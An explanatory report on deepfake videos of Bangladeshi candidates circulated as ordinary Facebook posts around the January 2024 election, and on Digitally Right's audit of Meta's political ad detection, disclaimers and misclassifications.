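# Deepfakes and undisclosed political ads on Facebook around Bangladesh's January 2024 election

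## Who examined Facebook before the 2024 election, and what did Meta's rules require?

Bangladesh elected its twelfth parliament on 7 January 2024. Around the time of the vote, two Bangladeshi organisations examined Facebook, the country's dominant social network. Dismislab, a fact-checking group, exposed deepfakes of politicians, which are videos made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Digitally Right, the research company that owns Dismislab, audited political ads, which are paid posts in the category that Facebook's parent company, Meta, reserves for social issues, elections or politics. The audit tested how well Meta recognises such ads and whether advertisers disclose who is paying.

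The deepfakes of politicians were ordinary posts, which pages and profiles publish without paying for distribution, and Digitally Right did not report deepfakes among the ads it studied. The evidence therefore does not support treating the deepfakes and the undisclosed political ads as one problem. Meta also had different rules for posts and for ads.

### An election without its main opposition

Sheikh Hasina's party, the Awami League, had governed since winning the December 2008 election. Until 2011, a non-partisan caretaker administration took charge before each vote. That year, after a Supreme Court ruling, Parliament abolished the system with an Awami League majority. The party's main rival, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), had wanted it back ever since. At least a year before the 2024 election, the BNP announced that it would boycott unless Hasina resigned and a neutral administration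 took over.

Two American democracy organisations, the National Democratic Institute and the International Republican Institute, sent a joint mission to study election violence. Their report, NDI/IRI (2024), describes how a large opposition rally on 28 October 2023 turned into a street battle with police and ruling-party supporters, in which one police officer died. The government then reportedly arrested more than 20,000 opposition leaders, members and supporters. The BNP stayed out of the election, leaving Awami League candidates to run against independents, many of whom were themselves Awami League members or former office-holders.

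According to International IDEA's *Bangladesh General Election, 7 January 2024*, the Awami League won 223 of the 300 directly elected seats, and independents close to it won another 62. Turnout was 40.9 per cent, down from 80 per cent in 2018. Given these results, a fake video or a hidden advertiser could not plausibly have changed who governed, but either could have mattered in a single constituency or to a voter deciding whether to heed the BNP's call to stay at home.

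Mass protests drove Hasina from office in the summer of 2024, only months into her new term, and an interim government took over. She fled to India and, as Amnesty International's *Bangladesh* (2026) reports, has since been sentenced to death in absentia. Bangladesh held its next parliamentary election in February 2026.

### Why Facebook mattered

In January 2023, Bangladesh had 44.7 million social media users, of whom 43.25 million used Facebook. The Business Standard's *Meta falls short in detecting political ads in Bangladesh* reproduces a Digitally Right press statement that gives these figures, which come from DataReportal, a publisher of internet statistics. Global Voices' *Bangladesh* (2024) summarises a study by the Tech Global Institute, a technology policy think tank, according to which both big parties were reaching millions of people through Facebook.

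In Prothom Alo's *How much parties spend on political advertising in Facebook*, senior BNP official Ruhul Kabir Rizvi said another reason the party used its Facebook pages was that the government controlled the media, which could not carry the BNP's statements in full. Rizvi was speaking for one side, but the NDI/IRI observers' account supports much of his complaint. They heard repeatedly that fear of government retaliation led journalists to censor themselves, and people often blamed the Digital Security Act of 2018 and its 2023 replacement, the Cyber Security Act. However, the observers did find some criticism of the ruling party in prominent newspapers.

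Both the government and the opposition used Facebook. In TechRadar's *Bangladesh elections*, Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury, the founder of Digitally Right, said the internet had become a major ground for dissent and also the main tool that those in power used, at great expense, to shape political narratives. The Awami League had announced plans in 2021 to train more than 100,000 "cyberwarriors". Sabhanaz Rashid Diya of the Tech Global Institute said in the same article that people still preferred face-to-face campaigning, especially in the countryside. Online platforms mattered most to those who opposed the government or the way it was holding the election.

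### Digitally Right and Dismislab

Digitally Right Limited is a private company that researches media and technology and trains journalists and activists in digital security. According to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes New Member* (2024), it also runs a disinformation lab that focuses mainly on platform accountability. Chowdhury, its managing director, is a journalist who also edits the Bangla edition of the Global Investigative Journalism Network. Badruddoza Babu, the chairman and other founding director, is an investigative journalist.

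Dismislab began under Digitally Right around mid-2022. In *Our journey*, Aman puts the team at about half a dozen people, who published 139 fact-checks and 28 longer research articles in 2024.

According to Dismislab's *Transparency*, Digitally Right owns Dismislab and funds it with income from research and other business. Digitally Right manages finances and operations, while Dismislab says it makes editorial decisions alone. An independent firm audits Digitally Right's accounts every year. The statement names no clients, so an outsider cannot tell from it whose money ultimately pays for the fact-checking.

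The two organisations have editorial independence, but the same company is behind both, and it says that holding platforms to account is part of its work. Agreement between the deepfake reports and the ad audit therefore adds little to the evidence. This does not make the findings wrong, but they rest on the published examples and counts.

Meta works with outside fact-checkers through a formal programme. Outside the United States, it relies on organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network or, in Europe, a sister body, according to Meta's *How fact-checking works*. In Bangladesh the programme started in 2020 with the India-based fact-checker Boom. The news agency AFP and a local group, Fact Watch, joined in May 2021, according to *Facebook adds AFP and Fact Watch to fact-checking program in Bangladesh* (Baig, 2021). The Daily Star's *Meta introduces fact-checking course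 in Bangladesh* names the same three organisations and no others. Dismislab is not among them. Its editorial policy says it follows the international network's standards, which is a weaker claim than saying the network has certified it.

Neither organisation was probably a Meta fact-checking partner. The evidence is negative, and the only list with a firm date is from 2021, so it does not prove their status in January 2024. Their status matters because Meta does not allow an ad to run when a partner rates it as false or altered, but a verdict from a fact-checker outside the programme does not automatically stop an ad.

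### What should happen to a political ad

Meta introduced its political ad rules in 2018 and extended them country by country. In 2019 it made its disclosure tools available to advertisers worldwide, but in most of the newly added countries it did not yet look for undeclared political ads. Enforcement began in Bangladesh on 7 September 2022, according to a later update to *Offering Greater Transparency for Social Issue, Electoral or Political Ads* (Schiff, 2019). The January 2024 vote was therefore the country's first parliamentary election under the full rules.

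Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* covers any ad by, for or about a candidate, political figure or party; any ad about an election or referendum; any ad about a social issue in the place where it runs; and anything that local law regulates as political advertising. "Social issue" is the loosest of these terms, and which ads it includes depends a good deal on how Meta interprets it in a given country.

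Before a candidate can run a campaign video as a paid ad on Facebook, they must complete what Meta calls authorisation, which Meta describes as proving who they are and where they live. This process checks the advertiser and is separate from any check on the ad's content.

The candidate then attaches a disclaimer, the "paid for by" notice that names the funder. The candidate must also provide a phone number, an email address, a website and a postal address, and Meta's guidelines require all of them to be working and correct for as long as the ad runs. Since July 2022, advertisers have also been able to use the name of a Facebook page as the disclaimer. Schiff presented this as a help to those who have no website or whose email address does not match their website. It probably does help them, but it also lets a notice name a page when voters want to know who is behind it.

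Meta then classifies the ad. If the candidate declares it as political, Meta has little to decide. If not, Meta has to identify it as political itself. Its reviewers and automated systems may reject the ad before it starts. Once the ad is running, automated systems can flag it or users can report it, and Meta stops it if it finds that the ad is political and has no disclaimer.

Finally, the ad goes into the Ad Library, Meta's public, searchable archive of ads on its platforms. Political ads stay there for seven years, with a range for the money spent, the number of times Facebook showed the ad, and the age, gender and region of the people who saw it. The archive also includes ads that Meta stops partway through their run because they lack a disclaimer.

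An ad that Meta does not classify as political gets none of this. It appears in the Ad Library only while it is active, without spending figures. Abrar notes in *Meta failed to identify 25 percent of political ads*, a later Dismislab study of a student election, that ads that ran and ended without classification "cannot be found later". The archive therefore keeps only the political ads that Meta recognised, including those it caught late, so nobody can use it afterwards to work out what share Meta missed. To find the missed ads, a researcher has to search while they are still live, and will see only those running on the days of the search.

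When Meta wrongly classifies an ad as political, such as one for a kitchen appliance, the ad stays in the archive for seven years, where anyone can count it. Political ads that Meta fails to detect aren't kept this way, so Digitally Right's audit is more reliable on wrongly flagged ads than on missed ones.

Pizuar Hossain, a law lecturer at East West University in Dhaka who took part in the 2024 audit, told Abrar that approval of political ads takes time and that the disclaimer reduces their reach. If that is right, a candidate whose ads are not classified as political avoids both the scrutiny and the delay. Hossain gave no figure for the lost reach, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

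Researchers concentrated on Meta partly because it was the only large platform with a public archive of political ads in Bangladesh that they could examine and criticize. Google, which owns YouTube, published no data on political ads in the country. TikTok banned political ads, but without a public archive it is hard to check whether any ran there anyway.

### The rule on digitally altered ads

In November 2023, two months before the vote, Meta announced a further duty for political advertisers. Meta's *Helping People Understand When AI Or Digital Methods Are Used* (2023) applies it to any political or social issue ad containing a photorealistic image or video, or realistic-sounding audio, that someone has digitally created or altered to do one of the following:

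- show a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do;
- show a realistic-looking person who does not exist or an event that did not happen, or change footage of a real event;
- show a realistic event that allegedly took place, using something other than a true image, video or recording of it.

Meta's disclosure rule covered conventional editing as well as AI. Cropping, colour correction and similar changes were exempt unless they mattered to the ad's claim. Advertisers had to make the disclosure by ticking a box when setting up the ad, and Meta would then add a notice to the ad and its Ad Library entry. If Meta found that an advertiser had failed to disclose, it would reject the ad, and it could penalise repeat offenders.

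On 3 January 2024, Meta updated its announcement to say that the disclosure rule would take effect on Thursday 11 January, four days after Bangladesh voted on 7 January. Advertisers could add disclosures to ads already running from 9 January. Fortune (2023) had reported a start date of 1 January, while *How Meta Is Planning for Elections in 2024* (Clegg, 2023) said only that the rule would start "in the new year".

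Meta said it would require disclosure "globally" and listed no exceptions, so the requirement's terms covered Bangladesh, but the rule took effect four days after the election. During the campaign, advertisers there did not have to disclose that a political ad contained a deepfake. They still had to follow Meta's existing rules for political ads, including the disclaimer requirement, and its general content rules.

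Meta's original policy covered ad material made or edited by any digital method. Meta has since narrowed the advertiser's duty to material made or edited with "third-party generative AI tools", in the version of the policy that announces automatic detection of AI-made ad content from 1 June 2026. That version also includes a note that the feature "may not be available in your region", but doesn't name the regions, so its current status in Bangladesh is unclear.

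The rule never covered ordinary posts. Meta announced only on 6 February 2024, a month after the vote, in an update to Clegg's article, that it was adding a way for users to disclose AI-generated video or audio they shared, so that it could label the content. Until then, an unpaid deepfake on a Bangladeshi page fell under Meta's general content rules and, if one of the three partner organisations took it up, its fact-checking programme.

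## What AI-made videos did Dismislab find, and were they ads?

Dismislab reported on at least four deepfakes of Bangladeshi politicians. Two appeared in mid-2023 and targeted people in the BNP. The other two appeared within about a day of the vote and showed independent candidates pulling out of races they were still contesting.

### Two BNP figures in mid-2023

On 30 July 2023, a video appeared on Facebook that seemed to show Nipun Roy Chowdhury, a member of the BNP's central executive committee. In *Deepfake videos of politicians spreading on Facebook*, Toma traced the footage to a web series featuring the Indian actress Sohini Sarkar. Someone had placed Chowdhury's face over Sarkar's. The original scene was strong proof that the video was fake, because it showed exactly what the maker had changed.

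The video of Rashed Iqbal Khan, acting president of the BNP's student wing, was made from a single photograph. It showed the logo of D-ID, a Tel Aviv company whose software animates still pictures so that the people in them appear to talk. Toma found that Khan had uploaded the photograph to his Facebook page on 21 February and that news outlets had since reused it. An AI-generated voice in the video gave Khan's age as 47, but official records listed his birth year as 1987, so he was 36 at most.

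The false age made the head of a student organisation look middle-aged. According to *Deepfakes for $24 a month*, a Financial Times report (Parkin, 2023), the Tech Global Institute called the video an effort to discredit him. In December, months after the video began to circulate, D-ID told the newspaper that it was "taking measures to block the user" for breaching its terms, which forbid disinformation. Blocking the user might prevent another video from the same account, but it would not remove copies already on Facebook. D-ID did not publicly identify the user.

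Other AI-made videos also circulated in the months before the election. The Indian fact-checker BOOM (2024) lists a deepfake of opposition leader Tarique Rahman speaking about Gaza and another of Harun-or-Rashid, head of the Dhaka police's detective branch. The fake Harun criticised Sheikh Hasina and urged people to boycott the election, so not all the deepfakes served the government's side. But Parkin found pro-government outlets and influencers promoting AI-made disinformation. In one video on X, a newsreader accused American diplomats of interfering in the election. The newsreader was "Edward", a stock avatar from HeyGen, a video generator that cost as little as $24 a month. Unlike the videos of Chowdhury and Khan, this one did not impersonate a real public figure.

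### Two candidates who had not withdrawn

The two fake withdrawals targeted Abdullah Nahid Nigar in Gaibandha-1 and Beauty Begum in Bogura-2, both women running as independents in northern Bangladesh. The Awami League had no candidate in either seat. It had left 26 constituencies to the Jatiya Party, a smaller party, after talks between the two, according to The Daily Star's *JP slumps to its worst showing* (2024). Nigar's and Begum's main rivals were therefore the Jatiya Party candidates, Shamim Haider Patwari and Shariful Islam Jinnah.

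In the first video, Nigar appears to announce that she is leaving the race. The caption attributes her withdrawal to respect for the prime minister's decision and asks people to vote for Patwari's symbol, the plough. The announcement may have sounded plausible to local voters because the Awami League had nominated a candidate in Gaibandha-1 and then withdrawn the nomination under its agreement with the Jatiya Party. Real withdrawals were also in the news. The Daily Star reported that 31 Jatiya Party candidates had announced their withdrawal in roughly the ten days before the vote, and 11 more quit on polling day. Unlike the fake Nigar, who endorsed an opponent, those candidates were protesting against an unfair election.

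Raso described how Dismislab checked the clip in *Fake News of Candidate withdrawing from election circulated on Facebook using deepfake video*. The lip movements did not match the words, and neither the voice nor the manner of speaking resembled Nigar's. The animated picture came from her Facebook profile. These findings suggested that the clip combined a still photograph with an artificial voice, the same basic technique as in the Khan video, though this time Raso did not identify the software.

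Dismislab also checked whether the announcement was true. Nigar had two Facebook pages, one with about 4,000 likes and the other with about 6,500, and both published graphics and videos calling her withdrawal a rumour. Recent photographs on several pages showed her visiting polling centres. For a voter, this evidence was more decisive than the evidence of AI use, because Nigar was still a candidate whether or not the announcement was made with AI.

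Raso's account mentions no detection software. Not using any may have been sensible. Sabhanaz Rashid Diya of the Tech Global Institute told Parkin that off-the-shelf detectors were particularly poor with languages other than English. But checking for mismatched lips and an unfamiliar voice works only on crude fakes. With better fakes, fact-checkers would depend more on the candidate's own denial.

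Aman reports in *How disinformation played during the Bangladesh national election* that the wording of the Begum video was remarkably similar to that of the Nigar video, and that both combined still images with computer-generated voices. The Facebook page Bornil Bogura circulated the Begum video, and another page, Gaibandha Gazette, circulated the Nigar video. Both pages had opened on the same day.

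The shared script and launch date suggest that one person or group made both videos, or at least that the makers coordinated, but they do not show who the makers were. Although Patwari and Jinnah stood to gain, that is not evidence that either of them, or their party, commissioned the videos. Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury of Digitally Right later said in Prothom Alo's *Deepfake and cheapfake fears in elections, 10 tactics used more* that finding the pages that spread disinformation is fairly easy, but finding the people behind them takes an investigation that fact-checkers cannot carry out.

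Accounts differ on when the videos appeared. BOOM dates both to Saturday 6 January, the eve of the vote. Raso and The Daily Star's *Deepfake video targeting Gaibandha-1 candidate surfaces on Facebook* (2024) report the Nigar video circulating on polling day, and Prothom Alo specifies that morning. These dates may both be right if someone posted the video late on Saturday and most people first saw it on Sunday, but none of the accounts gives the time of the first upload. The timing matters for estimating the video's effect, because a video posted on Saturday evening would have had all night to spread but would also have given Nigar longer to deny it before the polls opened.

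### Could the videos have changed the results?

Raso found comments such as "Good initiative taken" and "Good news" under the Nigar video on Gaibandha Gazette, and took them as a sign that many people believed it. The comments suggest that some did, but commenters are not a sample of voters, and a Patwari supporter had reason to welcome the news. Nobody established how many commenters lived in the constituency or changed their vote.

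Little is also known about how many people saw the videos. Aman describes them as widely circulated but gives no audience figure, only the combined electorate of the two constituencies, about 720,000 voters. Prothom Alo writes that the Nigar video went viral and confused many voters, but it doesn't give a count either. A page impersonating Nigar that also carried the video had only four likes in the screenshot that her real pages published as a warning. The video may still have reached many more people, because Facebook videos can travel far beyond a page's followers and Gaibandha Gazette was spreading the same clip.

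By the time The Daily Star published its report on polling day, the impersonating page and its copy of the video were no longer available. The newspaper did not say whether Meta or the page's owner had removed them.

The video may have reduced Nigar's lead, but she still won easily, by 22,658 votes. Daily Observer's *AL wins 3 seats, Ind 2 in Gaibandha* (2024) reports 66,149 votes for her and 43,491 for Patwari, figures that the returning officer confirmed.

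Begum's result was much closer. Jinnah won, and BOOM puts the margin at less than 3,000 votes. BOOM gives neither candidate's total and cites no official count, so the figure is best treated as a press report. If it is right, the deepfake could have accounted for the whole margin by keeping fewer than 3,000 Begum supporters at home, or by persuading fewer than 1,500 to switch to Jinnah, since each switch would have widened the gap by two votes.

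This arithmetic shows only that the video could have decided the seat. Showing that it did would require knowing how many of Begum's supporters saw the video before voting, how many believed it, and what they then did. No source reports any of this, and BOOM concedes that the effect on her vote may be impossible to establish.

Even good evidence that voters thought Begum had withdrawn would not show that the deepfake had misled them. According to Aman, Begum also complained that someone had opened a fake Facebook account in her name and used it to spread the same false claim. She may also have lost votes because of her past in the BNP. The Financial Express' *BNP expels two more central leaders for breaching discipline* lists her among former BNP officials in Bogura who had taken out nomination papers while the party was boycotting the election. BNP loyalists who obeyed the boycott would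 not have voted for her whether or not they saw the video.

### How much did deepfakes matter in this election?

Dismislab did not suggest that videos like the two withdrawal videos were common. Aman, reviewing the election soon afterwards, concluded that the use of AI-generated disinformation was "not widespread". Most of the false claims in the review involved older methods: photographs from earlier elections, invented quotations from diplomats, and fake "photo cards", the captioned graphics that Bangladeshi news outlets post on Facebook.

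People also faked candidates' withdrawals without AI. In Naogaon-5, someone used a fake account and a fabricated card to announce that an independent candidate had dropped out in favour of the Awami League. In Chattogram-8, a forged card copying the design of the television channel DBC News carried a similar claim. An independent candidate in Bogura told police that hackers had posted his withdrawal on his own account. The deepfakes of Nigar and Begum were versions of an existing trick, and there is no evidence that they fooled more people than a forged card did.

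A separate count supports Aman's judgement. Rahman, Dip and colleagues (2024) collected 200 reports from four fact-checking organisations, not including Dismislab, covering the period from 15 November 2023, when the election authorities announced the schedule, to polling day. After removing duplicates, they had 157 pieces of false content, of which only three (1.9 per cent) were deepfakes. They called the deepfake videos "amateurish". Ordinary video was the most common format, at 71.9 per cent, and often consisted of unrelated clips stitched together.

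The count is limited to what professional fact-checkers chose to debunk. Rahman and colleagues mention fake recordings of phone calls between political figures that circulated on Facebook but did not spread far enough for fact-checkers to take up. The count would also miss any deepfake good enough to escape notice, and it treats an item seen by a million people the same as one seen by fifty. Still, if deepfakes had been a major part of the campaign, four organisations looking for false content would very probably have found more than three.

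Sumon Rahman, the media researcher who led the study, attributes the low number to the BNP's boycott. He argues that with the main opposition absent and the overall result predictable, there was less reason to invest in deceiving voters. He made the same argument to BOOM, so the two sources are not independent. The study presents this explanation as an assumption and describes the question as slightly outside its scope.

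The assumption is reasonable, and the location of the withdrawal videos fits it. In both Gaibandha-1 and Bogura-2, the Awami League had stepped aside, leaving a real contest between an independent and a Jatiya Party candidate. Someone who wanted to influence a result had more to gain there than in a safe government seat. However, two cases are too few to confirm this, and there are other possible explanations. Prothom Alo later noted that AI was less advanced and less accessible at the start of 2024 than it subsequently became. Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury told Parkin before the vote that AI disinformation was still experimental and that most false content was made with conventional editing software. If forged photo cards were effective enough, few people needed deepfakes, whether or not there was a boycott.

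Those who worried more about deepfakes were concerned more with their timing than their number. Rahman himself warned that people new to the technology were more likely to believe it, and that debunking takes time that voters may not have. Prateek Waghre of India's Internet Freedom Foundation told BOOM that platforms were unlikely to respond in time to videos like those of Nigar and Begum. Dismislab and Nigar's own pages responded on polling day, but some people had probably voted by then. The same kind of false claim appeared again on 12 February 2026, the day of the next parliamentary election. In *Dueling false claims circulate about Khagrachhari candidates’ withdrawal*, Chakma describes a video in which a man resembling the candidate Samiran Dewan withdraws "at this final moment" and endorses a rival. A page run by Dewan's supporters posted a video of him visiting polling centres at 11:09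 that morning.

Diya thought the greater danger was that, once people know deepfakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine and embarrassing recording as fake. Parkin's example was from India, where a politician claimed that a leaked audio recording was fake and fact-checkers later rejected the claim. None of the accounts of Bangladesh's 2024 election describes a comparable case.

### Posts or ads?

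Toma writes that the Chowdhury video spread through Facebook posts and reels (short videos), and that the Khan video circulated on social media. Raso and Aman write that Facebook pages circulated the videos of Nigar and Begum. They do not report that anyone paid to distribute any of the four videos, and neither do BOOM or Parkin.

This does not prove that nobody paid to promote the videos. A Facebook page can pay to "boost" a post it has already published, which turns the post into an ad, and someone who later finds it there may see no sign of the payment. The fact-checkers do not report searching the Ad Library for the videos, and a search today would miss any boosted copy that Meta had not classified as political.

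On the available evidence, the four videos were ordinary posts, and calling them "deepfake political ads" would be wrong. Meta's rules for political ads, including the one on digital alteration, did not cover them. If someone had paid to boost the Nigar video, it would clearly have been a political ad, because it named two candidates and told people which of them to vote for.

Diya, a former Meta executive, had pointed out this gap to Parkin before the election. She said the large platforms' focus on AI in political ads would have limited effect in countries such as Bangladesh, where ads make up a smaller part of political communication.

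## What did Digitally Right find in Meta's Ad Library?

Digitally Right published its audit, *Hits and Misses*, on 25 December 2023, thirteen days before the vote. The researchers found that Meta missed political ads, accepted disclaimers with little information about who was paying, and wrongly classified many non-political ads as political. Most of their data came from the year ending 7 September 2023, the first for which Meta published figures on political ad spending in Bangladesh. That year ended four months before polling day, so the data mostly describe Facebook before the official campaign.

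### How the researchers worked

Over the year, advertisers spent $369,786 on 62,455 ads in the political category, or about $6 each, according to The New Nation's *Political parties spend Tk 4cr on Facebook adverts*. The researchers focused on 355 Facebook pages that had each spent more than $100 on such ads. Prothom Alo reported that the people running 72 of these pages had categorized them as political. The other 283 pages, which included businesses and news outlets, had run 43,630 ads. The researchers sampled 1,420 of these ads and judged whether each was really political. They also studied 314 disclaimers, and 683 ads that Meta had stopped for lack of transparency.

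None of this could reveal ads that Meta never recognised as political. To find some, the researchers searched the Ad Library for 30 keywords on four days over four months and looked through the ads live at the time.

### Political ads that Meta missed

The keyword searches turned up 50 undetected ads with clear political messages. Politicians and parties had placed 24 of them (48 per cent) from their own pages. More than 90 per cent named a party or political figure in the text, and 72 per cent showed a leader's photograph or a party symbol, according to the Digitally Right press statement in The Business Standard.

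Most of these ads were therefore clearly political. But the 90 per cent figure may partly reflect the search method. The 30 keywords probably included the names of parties and leaders, in which case the search would mainly have found ads containing those names and missed subtler ones. Digitally Right still found at least five ads that made political demands from pages with no obvious connection to politics.

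The most telling evidence is that Meta classified some ads as political when one page ran them but not when another page ran identical copies. In each such case, at least one of the decisions is wrong under any definition of a political ad.

Meta was also slow to catch some ads. One with a political message ran undetected for 372 days, and Facebook displayed it a million times, including repeat views by the same user. Meta probably caught this ad eventually, because the Ad Library gives display figures only for ads in the political category.

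Prothom Alo's article describes the 50 ads in two incompatible ways. It first says Meta was reviewing them for a possible ban, then later says Meta's algorithm completely failed to mark them as political. The second version matches the press statement and makes more sense, since Meta would hardly have failed to detect ads it was already reviewing under its political rules.

The 50 ads show that Meta missed political ads, including obvious ones, but not what share it missed. That share is the number of undetected political ads divided by the number of all political ads, detected or not, over the same period, and nobody knows either number for Bangladesh. The 50 ads can't be meaningfully compared with the 62,455 in the archive, because the 50 come from four days of searching with a short list of words and the 62,455 from a whole year. Dividing one by the other gives less than 0.1 per cent,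 which would make Meta's detection look better than the evidence justifies.

Researchers elsewhere have had more complete data. *Beyond the Guidelines* (Bouchaud and Liénard, 2024) studied 16 European Union countries using a dataset of all ads aimed at them, which Meta had to provide under the EU's Digital Services Act. It estimated that Meta acted on only 7.7 per cent of the political ads that advertisers had not declared. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, by Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, used 4.2 million political and 29.6 million non-political ads. The European rate may not hold in Bangladesh, where the language and the advertisers are different, but it makes it plausible that the 50 ads were a small part of what Meta missed.

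### Disclaimers that told voters little

Of the 314 disclaimers, 79.6 per cent had vague or insufficient addresses and only 16.9 per cent had full ones. In 47 per cent, the advertiser gave only a district name. Bangladesh has just 64 districts, so voters learn very little from this about where to find the advertiser. In 58 per cent of cases, the advertiser gave a Facebook page instead of a website, which may only lead voters back to the page that ran the ad.

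Nine advertisers, including a mayoral candidate and two politicians, gave none of the required information, but Meta ran their ads. Another ten gave only a phone number and a location. Prothom Alo also lists eight advertisers who gave no website and two who gave no address.

Prothom Alo mostly puts the number of disclaimers at 314 but in one place writes 318. The lower figure is almost certainly right. The percentages in The New Nation correspond to 250 inadequate addresses and 53 full ones out of 314. The remaining 11 match the nine advertisers who gave no information plus the two who gave no address. The share with full addresses, 16.9 per cent, doesn't correspond to any whole number out of 318.

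Prothom Alo's editorial on the study, *'Ghost' political adverts*, makes a more serious mistake. It reports that 80 per cent of the ads in Bangladesh did not follow Meta's policy, but the researchers' figure was for disclaimers. An advertiser can attach the same disclaimer to one ad or to hundreds, so the share of ads whose disclaimer had a poor address could be well above or below 80 per cent.

Digitally Right concluded that Meta does too little to check the details that advertisers enter. The nine empty disclaimers support this strongly, because even a simple online form can refuse a blank field. The vague addresses are weaker evidence, because Meta checks advertisers' identities separately when it authorises them. It may know who an advertiser is even when the public notice gives only a district, though that is of little use to voters, who see only the notice.

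### Ordinary ads that Meta called political

The researchers judged that about 25 per cent of the 1,420 sampled ads had been wrongly categorised as political. On commercial pages, the share was 43 per cent.

Single words seem to have caused some of the mistakes. Meta apparently classified ads for electronic appliances and matchmaking services as political because they contained the word "Minister", and "winner" caused similar errors. The researchers could see the ads and Meta's labels but not the software that assigned the labels, so these explanations are educated guesses, though fairly convincing ones.

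Other wrongly flagged ads sold textbooks, guidebooks and novels, or offered help with jobs, visas and study abroad. Meta seems to have treated these as ads about social issues, which is hard to defend under its own policy. Abrar, in *Undetected political ads slip through Meta’s system as Bangladesh heads for elections*, quotes the rule that ads mainly selling a product or service "might not be considered social issue ads". The exemption does not cover products or services that mention politicians, parties, elections or legislation. The researchers also counted as mistakes some flagged ads by companies that political figures owned. Under the policy, Meta was wrong to flag such an ad if it promoted only the product, but could defend the flag if the ad also named the owner.

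The sample almost certainly contained only ads that were already in the political category, so the 25 per cent figure should not be read as the chance that a non-political ad in Bangladesh would be flagged. The press statement says the researchers analysed "detected political ads". Ordinary ads disappear from the library when they end, so the researchers could not have gone back and sampled a year's worth of them. The totals also fit, since 43,630 ads would be about 70 per cent of the 62,455 in the category, a plausible share for 283 of its larger spenders.

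The 25 per cent is the share of ads in the political category that did not belong there. If commercial pages ran 10,000 non-political ads, and Meta flagged 43 of them along with 57 ads that really were political, then 43 per cent of the flagged ads would be mistakes. But Meta would have wrongly flagged fewer than one in 200 of the non-political ads.

*Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021) measured the second kind of rate in an experiment. Six people tried to place 238 ads on Facebook in the weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, and Facebook wrongly blocked 4.2 per cent of the non-election ads. That figure cannot be compared directly with the 25 per cent from Bangladesh, because the two percentages measure different things. A closer comparison comes from Bouchaud and Liénard, who found that more than 60 per cent of the ads Meta had moderated as political in the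 EU fell outside its guidelines.

Even that comparison is loose, because Bouchaud and Liénard looked at ads on which Meta itself had acted, while ads can also be classed as political because the advertiser declared them. Neither The Business Standard nor Prothom Alo separates the two groups in the Bangladeshi sample. If advertisers correctly declared many of the 1,420 ads, Meta made fewer of the decisions itself, and its error rate on those was higher than 25 per cent.

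Twenty-five per cent of 1,420 is about 355 ads, which is coincidentally also the number of pages in the study. The same share of all 43,630 ads would be roughly 10,900 mistakes in a year. If the researchers drew the 1,420 at random from the whole set, this estimate is accurate to within about 1,000 either way.

If they sampled in some other way, that figure may be far off. The press accounts do not describe the method, but 1,420 ads from 283 pages is almost exactly five per page. If the researchers took about five from each, a page with 20 ads counted for as much as one with 2,000, and 25 per cent is closer to the average error rate per page than to the rate across all the ads. The mix of pages matters because commercial pages had a much higher error rate. If they supplied half the sample, the rate on the remaining pages would have to be 7 per cent for the overall figure to be 25 per cent.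 If commercial pages also ran only a fifth of the 43,630 ads, the true overall rate would be about 14 per cent, or 6,200 ads.

The study included only shops that had spent more than $100 on ads in the political category, so these shops had already had many ads declared or flagged as political. The figures therefore don't describe Bangladeshi businesses in general, and the 43 per cent doesn't cover shops whose ads Meta always classified correctly.

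### Who was paying

The New Nation published spending figures for the ten pages that spent the most in the political category and for six other pages. Those six must have chosen different categories, because each spent enough to make the top ten.

| Page | Spending, September 2022 to September 2023 |
|---|---|
| **Ten largest political pages** | |
| BNP Media Cell | $9,751 |
| Zunaid Ahmed Palak | $7,544 |
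| Bangladesh Nationalist Party-BNP | $6,233 |
| Abul Khair Abdullah | $3,658 |
| Nouka Manei | $3,151 |
| Mohammad Abdus Salam | $2,866 |
| Bangladesh Awami League | $2,856 |
| Lion Alhajj Mohammad Imran | $2,110 |
| Mahmud Hassan Ripon | $1,953 |
| Gujab Noy Shotto Janun | $1,882 |
| **Pages in other categories** | |
| Press Xpress | $11,739 |
| Amar Netri Amar Ahongkar | $7,627 |
| BD Peoples Voice | $7,377 |
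| Banglar Samachar | $5,129 |
| Peoples Voice | $4,378 |
| Positive Bangladesh | $4,311 |

The BNP's two pages together spent $15,984, more than five times as much as the Awami League's official page. But according to Prothom Alo's report on the study, pages favouring the government and the Awami League together did more campaigning than the BNP. Palak, the state minister for information and communication technology, spent more than any other individual politician. He told Prothom Alo that he was trying to reach young people, who are more active on social media.

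The six pages in the lower part of the table spent $40,561, about two and a half times the BNP's total. Some look plainly partisan. The name Amar Netri Amar Ahongkar, for example, means "my leader, my pride", with "leader" in the feminine. But Prothom Alo does not say which of the little-known pages backed the government, and nobody showed that the Awami League paid for any of them. Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury, Digitally Right's founder, did not object to political advertising itself. He told the newspaper that the problem arises when it is unclear who is paying.

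Pages that openly called themselves political spent about $65,142 over the year, according to UNB (2024), or 18 per cent of the total. The other 82 per cent was not all hidden campaigning, since it includes the appliance ads and visa services that Meta had wrongly flagged, along with genuine ads about social issues.

UNB reported that in 2024 the Awami League's web team cited the BNP Media Cell's ranking as the biggest declared spender when asking whether "financial gains" lay behind what it called Facebook's lack of objectivity. The Media Cell spent $9,751 over a year, which is far too little to seriously explain the conduct of a company of Meta's size.

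The Awami League paid to promote far more posts than the BNP but spent much less on each, according to the media scholar Md. Sayeed Al-Zaman, writing for 360info just before the vote. He counted 1,653 paid posts by the Awami League since 2022, at an average of about $2.70 each, and 67 by the BNP, at about $130 each. His total for the BNP's spending, $8,684, is well below Digitally Right's, perhaps because he counted fewer pages. In December 2023, while the BNP was boycotting the election, the Awami League paid to promote 84 posts and the BNP 14.

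Spending also changed after the study year ended, so the audit is a poor guide to who bought political ads during the campaign, though a good one for the year before. The Daily Star's *Spin doctors go into overdrive ahead of polls* reported in late 2023, using the Ad Library, that the BNP's two pages had spent $19,531 over the previous twelve months. The Report's *Salman F Rahman and Zunaid Ahmed Palak lead in Facebook ad spending* put spending by Rahman, an adviser to Hasina, at $26,975 between September 2022 and 25 July 2024. Palak led the individual politicians in Digitally Right's data with $7,544, so most of Rahman's spending probably came after the study year, though some of it may have followed the election.

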